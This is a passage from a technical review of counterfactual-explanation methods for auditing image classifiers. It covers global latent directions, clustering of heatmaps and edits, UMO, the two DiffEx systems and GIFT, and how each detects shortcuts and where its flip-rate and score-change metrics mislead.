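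As many as 36 mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition at once, and each would have a flip rate of 100%. Each would move the code almost 3 units sideways to make 0.5 units of progress, and the sideways movement could change glasses, skin tone or anything else without affecting the score. The edits would look diverse because their irrelevant parts differed, even though the classifier used only one combination of features.

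This may not be what happened, because real scores aren't linear and Sobieski and Biecek don't report how far their images were from the boundary. They also don't report flip rates for random directions, which would help show how hard it was to flip a prediction within the 3-unit limit.

If the directions share a useful part and differ in their irrelevant parts, the shared part should be more informative than any single direction. One could compute the angles between the five age directions, or average them and look at the resulting edit. Skin is the obvious candidate for a shared feature, since all five directions altered it. The differences between directions would then help rule features out, which seems more useful than offering people a choice of explanations.

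### A face model edits banjos

Sobieski and Biecek also used the autoencoder they had trained on CelebA faces to edit pictures of everyday objects from ImageNet, a large image dataset. The target classifier was ResNet50, a widely used network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object. They tried to turn military uniforms into pajamas, banjos into acoustic guitars, and cowboy hats into sombreros. The g-directions flipped 91%, 88% and 90% of the predictions, respectively, and the h-directions flipped 79% to 85%.

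They conclude that the method remains effective even when the autoencoder's training data don't represent the test images. It does still flip the classifier's answer, but the result is much less convincing as an explanation of the classifier. CelebA's celebrity photos include some hats, but an autoencoder trained on them has had little chance to learn how a banjo differs from a guitar. Preechakul and colleagues had warned that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct a picture unlike its training data even when the picture's code lies in a region where edits make no sense.

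The flips could therefore come from blur, odd textures or distorted shapes that happen to push ResNet50 toward the other class. Sobieski and Biecek introduced some blur by shrinking each picture to 128 × 128 pixels for the autoencoder and enlarging the result to 256 × 256. They report no flip rate for pictures that went through this process without an edit. Their galleries show edited faces and X-rays but no edited pictures of banjos, so readers can't judge what changed in those.

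Even a generator that probably can't draw the target class properly can reach a flip rate of about 90%. This makes the rates of about 90% on X-rays less persuasive to an auditor too. The X-ray autoencoder was trained on X-rays, so its edits are more likely to be meaningful, but the auditor has to look at the pictures to tell whether they are.

### No known shortcut to find

None of these classifiers had a known, deliberately planted shortcut, so nobody could check whether a global direction found one, and Sobieski and Biecek didn't set out to. A direct test would be to train a classifier on skewed data, as Li and Xu did with toys and shapes, and see whether the direction changes the planted feature. The test would also need a second classifier without the shortcut, because if the directions found for both classifiers change the planted feature, they reveal only a correlation in the autoencoder.

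An easier check was possible with the existing X-ray classifier. Doctors drain pleural effusions with chest tubes, which count as support devices. One could move X-rays along the support-devices direction and record the classifier's score for pleural effusion. This would hint at whether tubes affect that score but wouldn't settle it, because the direction might also change the fluid.

Later papers discuss the method but don't include the missing test. Bender and Morik (2026) briefly criticize it in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* but don't rerun it. Bender and colleagues come closer to the missing test. They used classifiers with planted shortcuts, and they used an ordinary diffusion autoencoder with one direction per classifier to represent all single-direction methods.

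One classifier was supposed to detect blond hair, but in 98% of its training pictures the person's sex also predicted the label. The single direction changed hair color, sex and makeup together. The edit therefore included the shortcut, sex, but nothing in the picture distinguished it from hair color, the intended feature, or from makeup.

The stand-in flipped 54% of these faces, counting only flips that also worked on a surrogate classifier, a separately trained copy of the target. It flipped none of the images in a synthetic task with gray squares. These low rates shouldn't count against Sobieski and Biecek's method, because the stand-in used a fixed step size, while their method searches for a suitable step on each image. The mixture of features is more relevant to their method, since a g-direction also follows the steepest route to the boundary.

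Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) soon took a stricter view of what an edit can show. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, they argue that definite conclusions are impossible when an edit can change anything in the picture. In one of their examples, an existing method turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird, by changing its head, its feathers, the branch and the copyright caption. They instead choose a region in advance and leave every pixel outside it unchanged, so if changing only the head flips the prediction, the branch can't be responsible.

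This is an improvement, but it requires access to the classifier's gradients and makes a separate edit for each picture. It also can't isolate features that overlap in space. For example, an age classifier might respond to wrinkles or skin tone, which occupy the same regions of the face.

Sobieski and colleagues also repeated the experiment with arbitrary brush-shaped regions that covered 10% to 20% of the picture and often missed the pixels that mattered most to the classifier. Their system still flipped 88% of the predictions for zebras and sorrel horses, and 97% for two other pairs of animals. They present this as a sign of versatility, but it also limits what even these edits prove. If an edit to almost any patch can flip the answer, a successful edit to the head shows that changing the head can change the prediction, but not whether the classifier relied on the head in the original picture.

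## 2024 and 2025: grouping images and edits into shared patterns

Sobieski and Biecek's age direction changed different features in different people. A classifier may also rely on different features in different pictures. If so, a single direction for the whole dataset will miss some of them or blend them together. An alternative is to collect many individual explanations, sort them into clusters, and look for what the explanations in each cluster have in common.

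### Clustering heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with heatmaps. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers looked for similar behavior in a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects. They explained each prediction with a heatmap, which divides the classifier's score among the pixels. On many horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing the tag made the classifier much less confident, and pasting one onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

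Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, so spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, automates the search. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, links each one to those most similar to it, and splits the resulting network into clusters. The horse heatmaps formed four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. SpRAy also revealed that a second classifier recognized airplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the picture. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this shortcut.

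SpRAy clusters heatmaps because clusters of the photographs would reflect what they show, whether or not the classifier uses it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added an automatic score for how suspicious a cluster is, based on how clearly it separates from the rest. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) replaced heatmaps with vectors that record how much each concept inside the network contributed to a prediction. Researchers still use SpRAy, for example in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025).

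In a recent test, Delzer and Bender planted shortcuts in sets of 1,000 images, leaving as few as ten images in each group where the shortcut and the label disagreed. Automatic clustering almost never separated the groups well enough to be useful, so they plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. Drawing them by hand worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was a bright or dark background behind a square. It worked poorly on faces with a watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling. Only six of the 30 unsmiling faces they assigned to the bold-watermark group belonged there.

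When SpRAy missed the planted shortcut, it may sometimes have found another real one. For a blond-hair classifier with sex as the planted shortcut, it often grouped the heatmaps by background color. Delzer and Bender suspect that background color happened to correlate with hair color in their small sample, in which case the classifier may have relied on it.

### What to cluster instead

A heatmap shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not what would have to change there. If it highlights a patch of skin, the classifier could be responding to color, texture or brightness. More recent methods cluster one of the following:

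- **Images**, represented by their latent codes. A cluster contains pictures that look alike to the encoder.
- **Edits**, represented by edit vectors. An edit vector is the latent code of a counterfactual image minus the code of the original. A cluster contains pictures that needed a similar change.
- **Explanations in words**, such as "removing the passport makes this picture public". A cluster contains explanations on a similar topic.

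X-rays with and without chest drains may form two clusters of images even if drains don't affect the target classifier's output. Edit vectors are more informative about the classifier because each one comes from an attempt to change its output.

### DifCluE: clusters of images

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) clusters images to find a separate edit for each type of picture within a class, since one melanoma may stand out for its uneven color and another for its irregular border. It encodes the images with a diffusion autoencoder and applies k-means to the semantic codes. K-means picks K centers, then repeatedly assigns each code to the nearest center and moves each center to the average of its codes. *DifCluE* then trains a linear classifier to recognize each cluster and uses the classifier's weight vector as that cluster's edit direction.

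To test this, Jain and colleagues gave two CelebA attributes the same label and checked whether clustering could separate them. They took faces with neither attribute and edited each face toward each cluster. They then used a separate network, trained to recognize CelebA attributes, to check whether the intended attribute had appeared. They compared DifCluE with DISSECT, a 2021 method that must retrain its generator to add more kinds of edit.

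| Merged pair | Attribute | DifCluE | DISSECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive and eyeglasses | Attractive | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| | Eyeglasses | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Young and smiling | Young | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| | Smiling | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Open mouth and heavy makeup | Mouth slightly open | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| | Heavy makeup | 0.81 | 0.61 |

By the network's classification, 75% of the faces that DifCluE edited toward the eyeglasses cluster gained glasses. This is a good result because the clustering algorithm had no labels for glasses, but it was given the number of groups to look for, which an auditor usually wouldn't know. The methods performed about equally on several other measures, such as how easily a network could tell the two kinds of edit apart.

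DifCluE clusters images by class rather than clustering edits by their effect on a classifier's output, so it does not audit a target classifier. It uses the attribute network only to evaluate the results. DifCluE would produce the same glasses direction even if a target classifier trained on the merged label ignored glasses. One could audit the target classifier by running it on the edited faces, but this would test only features that stood out enough to form a cluster.

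### Counterfactual trajectories and skin lesions

Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Counterfactual Trajectories with Latent Diffusion Models for Concept Discovery*, started from the classifier instead. Theirs was a ResNet50 that sorted close-up photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses. The photographs came from ISIC, a public collection with 29,468 images after the removal of duplicates. The method has three steps:

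1. **Generate trajectories.** A diffusion model, fine-tuned on the skin photographs, adds some noise to a picture and removes it in ten steps. At each step, it estimates the finished picture, and the classifier's gradient pushes the result toward a chosen diagnosis. Saving every estimate gives a series of pictures leading from the original to the counterfactual, called a trajectory. With seven possible target diagnoses for each of 23,868 training images, this produced 1,861,704 pictures.
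2. **Learn a new code.** A variational autoencoder, or VAE, trains on all these pictures. It compresses each one into a short code, and a penalty encourages each number in the code to represent a separate feature. The pictures within a trajectory differ mainly in ways that affect the classifier, so the code should represent those differences well.
3. **Search the code.** A version of StylEx's AttFind sets one number at a time to each whole value from −3 to 3, decodes the picture, and records how much the probability of the target diagnosis changes. It averages these changes over many images and ranks the results.

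The search sets a number to a value instead of adding to it, so the edits differ in size from picture to picture. Setting a number to 3 moves it by five units in a picture where it was −2, but by one unit where it was 2. These edits are therefore closely related to global directions but not identical to them.

The counterfactual images themselves were good. In a test on melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles), all of them flipped the classifier's answer, compared with 87% for DiME. The search then found the following edits, among others:

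| Diagnosis the edit favored | Visible change | Images on which its probability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Darker lesion and surrounding skin | 83.9% |
| Melanoma | Darker lesion, brighter surrounding skin | 80.0% |
| Melanoma | Dark corners in the photograph | 73.0% |
| Nevus | Redder lesion and skin | 83.7% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Whiter lesion and skin | 80.3% |
| Dermatofibroma, a benign growth | White patch in the center | 65.2% |

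Dark corners are the clearest shortcut in the table. They are a known artifact of the ISIC photographs, not a sign of disease. Adding them made the classifier more likely to predict melanoma, and removing them made it more likely to predict nevus.

The color changes also match biases in the data. On a scale from 0 to 255, the skin around nevi had an average red value of 208, the highest of any diagnosis, compared with 188 around melanomas. The edit suggests that the classifier uses this correlation. The white patch looks more like a legitimate feature, because dermatologists recognize a white, scar-like center as a sign of dermatofibroma.

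The percentages count every image on which the probability rose at all, even from 1% to 2%, so they are not flip rates. For the VAE, Varshney and colleagues favored accurate reconstruction over separating the features because diagnosis depends on fine texture, and one number in the code remained entangled. That number strongly affected every diagnosis, but changing it altered the pictures in ways that were hard to interpret.

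### Clustering the edits

Changing one number at a time can miss a feature that the code spreads over several numbers. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, therefore dropped the search and clustered edit vectors. A full audit along these lines would work as follows:

1. Choose a target class. Take images that the classifier assigns to other classes, and hold some of them out for testing.
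2. Make a counterfactual image x′ for each remaining image x. Discard any that fail to change the classifier's answer to the target class.
3. Encode both pictures and subtract: Δz = z(x′) − z(x).
4. Divide each edit vector by its length, so that only its direction matters: u = Δz / ‖Δz‖.
5. Group these vectors with spherical k-means, a version of k-means that compares angles.
6. Average the vectors in each cluster and rescale the average to length one. This gives one direction d_k per cluster.
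7. Add αd_k to the codes of the held-out images, decode them, and run the target classifier. Compare its answers with those for decoded but unedited copies, and count the flips. Repeat with random directions of the same length.

Discarding failed counterfactuals, counting flips and testing random directions are additions to the published method. The other steps come from Varshney and colleagues, who made the counterfactual images with the first stage of their 2024 method but kept only the last picture of each trajectory. DifCluE skips steps 2 to 4 because it clusters the codes of images, not the differences between codes.

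The encoder came from Stable Diffusion and represents each picture with 4,096 numbers. Varshney and colleagues suggest trying a diffusion autoencoder in future work, so the procedure remains untested on the semantic codes that Sobieski and Biecek used.

Clustering is useful when the classifier relies on different features in different images. Suppose that removing a drain flips the prediction for half of the X-rays and darkening the picture flips it for the other half. If these edits are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average, rescaled to length one, is (0.71, 0.71). This average edit changes both features in every picture, which wrongly suggests that flipping a prediction requires both changes. Two clusters would recover the two separate edits.

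The six directions that Varshney and colleagues present raised the probability of the target diagnosis in 70.5% to 85.4% of unseen skin photographs. These figures again count any rise, even one too small to change the prediction, although the researchers write that the directions "reliably flipped classifier predictions". An auditor also can't tell from the success rates how far the probability rose. The directions for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma both scored 70.5%, but when the researchers chose the best direction for each image, the average gain was 22 percentage points for melanoma and only 4 for squamous cell carcinoma.

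Success also depends on step size. The squamous cell direction succeeded on 51.5% of images with a step of 60 and on 70.5% with a step of 80. The reported success rate for each of the six directions is from the step size that worked best among those tried, which makes the rates look somewhat better than they would with a step size fixed in advance.

Many of the directions also added pink or violet tones, whatever the target diagnosis. Varshney and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the diffusion model tends to add these colors, the classifier has learned to associate them with disease, or they are real medical signs. They propose grayscale tests to tell these apart. One could also regenerate each picture without guidance from the classifier and subtract the resulting change from the edit vector. If the pink or violet tones disappeared, the diffusion model would be the likely cause.

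### How many clusters?

K-means needs to know the number of clusters in advance. Varshney and colleagues chose it with the silhouette score, which compares a vector's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. Using it to choose the number of clusters gave between five and eight, depending on the diagnosis. But the score requires at least two clusters, so it cannot show that all the edits belong together. If a classifier's score is linear in the code, the shortest edits for all pictures are parallel, but the procedure would still divide them into groups based on noise or quirks of the generator.

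Something like this may have happened with melanoma. The average cosine between its eight directions was 0.68, or an angle of about 47 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular. The eight directions therefore have a lot in common and can't be treated as eight independent features the classifier uses.

When Varshney and colleagues varied the number of clusters, K, from four to nine, the share of images that responded to at least one direction hardly changed for most diagnoses, but the directions did. A stable share is good enough for someone who wants an edit that works, but an auditor wants to know whether a feature such as a "purplish core" is real or appears only when K is eight. Repeating the clustering with several values of K, and trusting only directions that keep reappearing, would help auditors tell the difference.

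### Rare shortcuts and opposite edits

Averaging can hide a rare shortcut. Suppose one cluster contains 990 edits that change the lung and ten that remove a hospital's marker. If the two changes are perpendicular, the average direction is only 0.6 degrees from the lung direction, and moving three units along it changes the marker by 0.03 units. The direction may still flip nearly every held-out picture, and its high flip rate would not show that the marker matters.

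Adding clusters doesn't necessarily help, because k-means may split the 990 lung edits several ways before it isolates the other ten. Varshney and colleagues couldn't find a reliable direction for nevus, probably because nevi dominate the dataset, leaving fewer pictures to turn into nevi. An auditor should look individually at the pictures that none of the directions flips.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags pictures one at a time instead of clustering them. In a set of bird photographs where landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, it flagged about 70% of the exceptions and no more than 7.3% of either typical group. It did equally well on a group of 184 exceptions and a group of 56. But only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures were exceptions, so a person would still have to sort through them to work out the shortcut.

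Edits can also cancel out when averaged. Suppose a classifier treats both very dark and very bright X-rays as abnormal. Making them look normal means brightening the dark ones and darkening the bright ones. If there are equal numbers of each, the edit vectors e and −e average to zero, even though exposure affects every prediction. Spherical k-means can separate them, since they point in opposite directions, but only if K is large enough. An auditor who wants to treat them as one feature has to reverse half of the vectors before averaging.

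Pooling edits toward a class with edits away from it causes the same cancellation, so the procedure handles each target class separately. AttFind has a related problem. Its filter could discard a coordinate that controls exposure, because moving that coordinate in either direction may raise the average score. In 2024 Varshney and colleagues deliberately kept such coordinates, arguing that a feature's effect need not be steady along a straight line.

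### DeX: from single explanations to a biased dataset

Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, clustered explanations written in words. Their system, DeX, produces these explanations without generating edited pictures. It explains classifiers that decide whether a photograph is private or public from its embedding, a vector from a model that places images and text in the same space.

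For each private photograph, one AI model writes a description and another reduces it to tags, such as "woman", "license" and "issuing agency". DeX then tries every combination of up to three tags. It turns each combination into a direction by subtracting the embedding of a neutral phrase from the embedding of the tags and rescaling the result to length one. It subtracts this direction from the photograph's embedding and checks whether the classifier's answer changes to "public". From the combinations that change the answer, it keeps up to three that differ from one another and balance a confident new answer against a small change.

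DeX found at least one such explanation for 99% of the correctly classified private photographs in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% in VISPR. Baia and Cavallaro also tried 200 random changes per photograph. At least one of these changed the answer with a confidence of 0.5 or more for 22% of the photographs in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR. At a threshold of 0.7, the figures fell to 3% and 26%. Meaningful tags clearly did better than random changes, but random changes worked often enough on VISPR that a flip rate needs to be compared with a random baseline.

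The classifiers are linear, so subtracting the direction for "license" lowers the "private" score by the same amount for every photograph. Each combination of tags is likewise already a direction that changes the score equally across the whole dataset. The explanations vary because the photographs have different tags and start at different distances from the decision boundary.

To look for patterns across a dataset, Baia and Cavallaro used BERTopic, a program that converts the explanations into vectors, clusters them, and names each cluster. The topics for VISPR were varied, including documents, phones, events, and cars with visible license plates, while those for PrivacyAlert were mostly about nudity, sex, and intimate moments. A classifier trained on PrivacyAlert may therefore have learned a narrow idea of privacy, and could misclassify a photograph of a passport. No single explanation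 would have revealed this, because nudity is a good reason to call one photograph private.

Baia and Cavallaro did not search for the best clustering settings, and they caution that other settings might produce different topics. A separate image tagger confirmed only about three-quarters of the tags in the explanations, and DeX sometimes left out "people" even when the description mentioned them. A shortcut such as a photograph's exposure could appear among the topics only if the first model described it.

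## 2024 and 2025: ranking learned directions and putting them into words

Clustering sorts counterfactual edits into groups, but a person still has to work out what the edits in each group have in common. In 2024 and 2025, several teams automated more of that work with systems that rank edits by how strongly they affect the target classifier, describe them in words, or both. Some systems find a direction, then look for words that fit it. Others start from a list of words and test each one on the classifier, which makes the result easier to read but limits it to features on the list.

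### UMO: searching first and naming afterward

*Unsupervised Model Diagnosis*, by Yinong Oliver Wang and colleagues, presents a system called UMO that uses the target classifier's gradients to find a direction. It starts with a random vector Δs in StyleSpace, adds it to the codes of many generated pictures, and adjusts it to reduce

L = L_target + 10 · L_CLIP + 100 · L_SSIM + L_reg

- L_target is low when the classifier gives the edited picture the opposite of its original answer.
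- L_CLIP is low when CLIP still assigns the edited picture to the same class as the original.
- L_SSIM penalizes changes to the picture's structure.
- L_reg adds up the absolute values of the numbers in Δs, which favors edits that change few coordinates.

The CLIP term serves the same purpose as Li and Xu's penalty for overlap with the target attribute. Without it, UMO's search flipped a gender classifier simply by changing the person's apparent gender.

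A high flip rate would be good evidence of a shortcut if CLIP always identified the true class correctly, but CLIP has learned associations of its own. If it links lipstick with women, adding lipstick changes CLIP's prediction too, and the loss steers the search away from a shortcut that the target classifier may also use. An X-ray audit would need a model in CLIP's role that can detect a collapsed lung without relying on chest drains.

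UMO optimizes several vectors at once. For each picture, it updates only the vector that works best, so that the vectors specialize in different features. (The published pseudocode selects the vector with the highest L_target, which is the one that works worst. A correct implementation would select the lowest.) In a run with four vectors on a gender classifier, one changed contrast and skin tone, one increased exposure, one added smiles and one removed them.

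The team also ran the search in a diffusion model by training an Asyrp network against the target classifier, so UMO is an example of an h-space audit of a separate classifier. The diffusion edits were harder to optimize, which the team attributes to the limited range of changes that h-space allows.

To name a direction, UMO compares the change in the pictures with changes in text:

1. Encode each original and edited picture with CLIP, and subtract to get Δh.
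2. For each candidate word, encode a phrase such as "an image of a face, smiling" and the plain phrase "an image of a face", and subtract to get Δt.
3. Score the word by the average dot product of Δh and Δt.
4. Pick the word with the highest score. For each later pick, multiply a word's score by one minus its similarity to the closest word already chosen.

GPT-4 writes the list of candidates, so nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance.

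Unlike Sobieski and Biecek, the UMO team tested this on classifiers with planted shortcuts. They trained a gender classifier on 10,000 smiling men, 10,000 unsmiling women, and only 100 unsmiling men and 100 smiling women. UMO's top word was "smiling". For a glasses classifier with a planted lipstick shortcut, the top word was "lipstick". For an age classifier with a planted bangs shortcut, "bangs" came second to "brown hair".

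The team then found that 85.8% of brown-haired faces in CelebA are labeled young, and concluded that UMO had revealed a second, unplanned shortcut. That is plausible, but most CelebA faces are labeled young anyway, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Changing only the hair color and running the classifier again would be a better check.

A word's score measures only how well it matches the visible change. For the lipstick direction, "lipstick" scored 0.127, "full lips" 0.111 and "bleeding lips" 0.090. After the adjustment for similar words, "red hair" and "yellow teeth" were among the top five. The team says those changes were visible in the pictures, but the scores don't measure whether they helped flip the classifier's prediction.

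*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier naming method, Text-To-Concept, for often producing generic descriptions unrelated to the decision. The paper's system, FaithTrace, also uses a model of images and text to connect words to the classifier's internal features, but ranks the words by their influence on the prediction.

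### DiffEx for microscopy: learning directions, then ranking them

Biologists often want to know what a drug does to cells, and a classifier can sometimes tell treated cells from untreated ones by differences that people struggle to see. Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues (2025) built *DiffEx* to show those differences. It trains a diffusion autoencoder much as StylEx trains its GAN, appending the classifier's output to the semantic code and penalizing reconstructions that change that output.

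DiffEx then learns a set of directions. For each one, a small network N_k takes a picture's code z and returns a vector, which gives the edit

z + α · N_k(z) / ‖N_k(z)‖

The vector can differ from picture to picture, so this is an editing rule and not strictly a global direction. Contrastive training rewards each rule for having similar effects on different pictures and effects unlike those of the other rules.

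DiffEx uses the target classifier again only to rank the edits by their average effect on the predicted probability. The procedure is nearly the same as StylEx's AttFind.

Bourou's team used 70,000 photographs of faces and two sets of microscope images. One set showed breast cancer cells with and without Latrunculin B, a toxic compound. The three top directions toward "treated" had different effects:

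- One removed the cytoplasm, the material around the nucleus, and left a single nucleus in the frame.
- Another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept some of the cells.
- The third drew the nuclei together and weakened the red channel, which marks a structural protein.

The other set showed cells treated with Nocodazole, which scatters a cell structure called the Golgi apparatus. Here every direction reproduced the same scattering. The researchers suggest this is because the images had only two color channels. The contrastive loss may also play a part. It compares edits only by their effect on the code, so directions that count as different can still make the same visible change in the decoded pictures.

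Including the classifier's output in the code creates another risk. An edit may simply raise that number. To produce a picture that matches the higher score, the decoder could change everything that usually accompanies a high score, whether or not the classifier uses it.

Bourou and colleagues also ran Sobieski and Biecek's method on the same tasks. On faces, it moved the classifier's score further than DiffEx did, but it changed several features, while DiffEx mainly shortened the hair. On both sets of cells, it produced no meaningful explanation. They suspect that one source image isn't enough when cells vary so much. They compared image quality and similarity to the original, but not flip rates, so the comparison doesn't show which method explains a classifier better.

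People have to name the directions that DiffEx finds. This works for cells when a biologist already knows what the drug does, but it is harder when the visible change is unfamiliar.

### A second DiffEx: starting from a vocabulary

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, gave the name DiffEx to a different system, which begins with words. They show GPT-4 a few pictures from a domain and ask for a detailed hierarchy of features. For faces, one branch runs from facial hair to beards to particular styles, such as the Balbo beard. An editing tool built on a text-to-image model then adds each feature to a set of sample pictures, and the target classifier scores the results:

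f(s) = average over pictures x of C( g(x, s) )

Here s is the term, g is the editing tool and C is the classifier's score. f(s) is computed on the same sample pictures for every term, so sorting terms by f(s) gives the same order as sorting them by the average change in score.

Testing every term and combination would take too long, so the system uses beam search. It scores the broad categories, keeps the best few above a threshold, and expands only those. It keeps a narrower term only if it scores higher than its parent. This saves many edits, but the search can miss a strong feature whose broad category scores poorly. For example, if "medical devices" produces a mixture of wires and pacemakers that barely affects the score, the search will never try "chest drain".

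The method needs no training for a new classifier, and its editing tool can handle whole scenes as well as faces. Adding a collar made a cat-and-dog classifier much more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because collars were more common on the dogs in its training photographs. Removing caviar made another classifier more likely to label a meal as fast food. Edits could also have a larger effect together than separately. In one example, changing only a person's lip color or only their eye makeup barely affected an age classifier, but changing both made it classify the person as much younger.

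Some terms explain very little, such as "glaucoma", the top term for a classifier of retinal disease. Glaucoma is itself an eye disease, and the editing tool determined how it was depicted, so a doctor learns almost nothing from the term about which part of the picture mattered.

### Large score changes with few flips

Kazimi and colleagues and the microscopy system both rank features by average score change, which can give a very different order from ranking by flip rate. Suppose one edit lowers the probability of "collapsed lung" from 0.95 to 0.60 on every X-ray. The average change is 0.35, but with the decision boundary at 0.5, the flip rate is zero. If another edit lowers the probability from 0.55 to 0.45 on every X-ray, the average change is only 0.10, but every prediction flips.

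There is a limit to how far the two measures can disagree. A probability that stays on the same side of 0.5 can change by at most 0.5, and one that crosses can change by at most 1. If m is the average absolute change and r is the flip rate, then m ≤ r + 0.5(1 − r), which means

r ≥ 2m − 1

Kazimi's team reports an average change of 0.97 for the base color of a leaf, 0.74 for eyebrows and 0.50 for makeup. If these are changes in a two-class probability, the leaf edit flipped at least 94% of predictions, the eyebrow edit flipped at least 48%, and the makeup edit might have flipped none.

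An experiment by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, shows a further problem with averages of absolute changes. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal that differ only in the position of their legs. They could change one feature at a time, without the side effects of an image editor. In the training pictures, color helped to predict the kind of animal when the legs were ambiguous. Block shape was also correlated with the label but gave no extra information in those cases. The other features had no relation to the label.

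| Feature changed | Flip rate | Median absolute change in score | Share of the change that follows a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (true cause) | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Color | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background color | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The decision boundary is at a score of zero, and the scores are not probabilities. Changing the color typically moved the score by 0.89 but flipped only one prediction in 14. Rotation and bending rank above block shape by median absolute change, even though only shape was correlated with the label, because this measure ignores the direction of the change. The R² column shows that changing the shape tended to push the score in a consistent direction, while rotating the animal moved it up or down more or less at random.

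An average of absolute changes counts this random movement as influence. An average of signed changes would cancel it, but would also cancel real effects in opposite directions, as Denton and colleagues' measure does. An auditor should therefore report both averages and the flip rate. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property* (Penzel, 2026) proposes a significance test to help judge whether a measured score change could be due to chance.

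### GIFT: hypotheses from many counterfactuals

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, combine a search guided by the classifier with names that they can test. Their method has four stages:

1. Make counterfactual images for many pictures, using an existing method such as ACE.
2. Have a vision-language model describe what changed in each pair.
3. Give a language model all the descriptions, along with the classifier's answers before and after each edit, and ask for features that might explain the classifier in general.
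4. Test each proposed feature by adding it to pictures that lack it and removing it from pictures that have it.

The last stage takes a lot of computation, so the researchers filter the features first. A model checks which pictures contain each feature, and the researchers calculate how much the feature's presence reveals about the classifier's answer. They drop features with a weak relationship to the answer. This could discard a feature that matters, such as the noise measurement in Wilming and colleagues' example, which is statistically unrelated to the best classifier's answer even though changing it alone changes that answer.

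For the features that remain, GIFT calculates two measures. With the classifier's answer f written as 1 or 0, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = average over pictures of [ f(with the feature) − f(without it) ]

The other measure is PNS, the probability of necessary and sufficient cause. It is the share of pictures for which the classifier's answer changes to 1 when the feature is added or to 0 when it is removed. CaCE equals PNS minus the share of pictures that flip in the opposite direction. For a classifier of old and young faces, glasses had a PNS of 16.0% and a CaCE of 11.5%, so 4.5% of faces flipped in the opposite direction and 20.5% flipped in total.

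The results for that classifier show why the test is necessary:

| Feature | PNS | CaCE | Strength of relationship with "old" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, plus wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes | 28.9% | 26.8% | 65.6% |
| Glasses alone | 16.0% | 11.5% | 16.5% |
| Forehead wrinkles | 7.0% | 6.5% | 26.4% |
| Receding hairline | 5.0% | 2.0% | 29.9% |
| Neck wrinkles | 3.5% | 3.0% | 28.1% |

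A receding hairline was the single feature most strongly related to the answer "old", but changing it rarely changed the answer. Glasses had the largest effect, which suggests a shortcut. Zablocki and colleagues take the small effects of most single features as a sign that the classifier is robust.

Other experiments with GIFT suggest that the edits may instead have been too weak. In these, 12 classifiers were trained on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, each with a known rule such as "there is a metal object". GIFT ranked the correct rule first in 11 cases, but the CaCE of those rules ranged from 24% to 72%, when a perfect edit and a perfect classifier should give 100%. A scene may contain several metal objects, for example, and removing only some of them doesn't change the correct answer. A small effect may therefore be due more to the editor than to the classifier.

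In the remaining case, the rule was "there is a red metal object", but GIFT proposed only "red object" and "metal object", with CaCEs of 42.9% and 11.6%. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the CaCE rose to 61.6%.

The hardest test used a classifier that predicts from a dashboard photograph whether a car can turn right. Its makers had trained it to predict "no" when there were vehicles in the left lane. GIFT's three strongest explanations for "no" were dense traffic, with a CaCE of 51%, dense traffic in the left lane (45%), and dense traffic close to the car (27%). GIFT found the planted shortcut but ranked it below a broader explanation that looks less like a shortcut. Adding dense traffic to a street probably adds cars to the left lane too. Adding traffic everywhere except the left lane would show how much of the 51% is due to the shortcut.

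### Shortcuts without a word

When language models proposed hypotheses without seeing counterfactuals, none of their lists included the left lane. An audit based on such a list would have tested rain, darkness and pedestrians and missed the problem. Kazimi's team acknowledges that its own vocabulary has this limitation, especially in specialized fields. GIFT's success depended on its counterfactuals, which came from the classifier and showed cars appearing on the left.

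Comparing the pictures also mattered. When Zablocki and colleagues had a model describe each picture in a pair separately instead of describing the change, the number of correct rules for the simple scenes fell from 11 to four. The left lane also disappeared from the list of explanations, since a caption for a busy street may not mention a single car in it.

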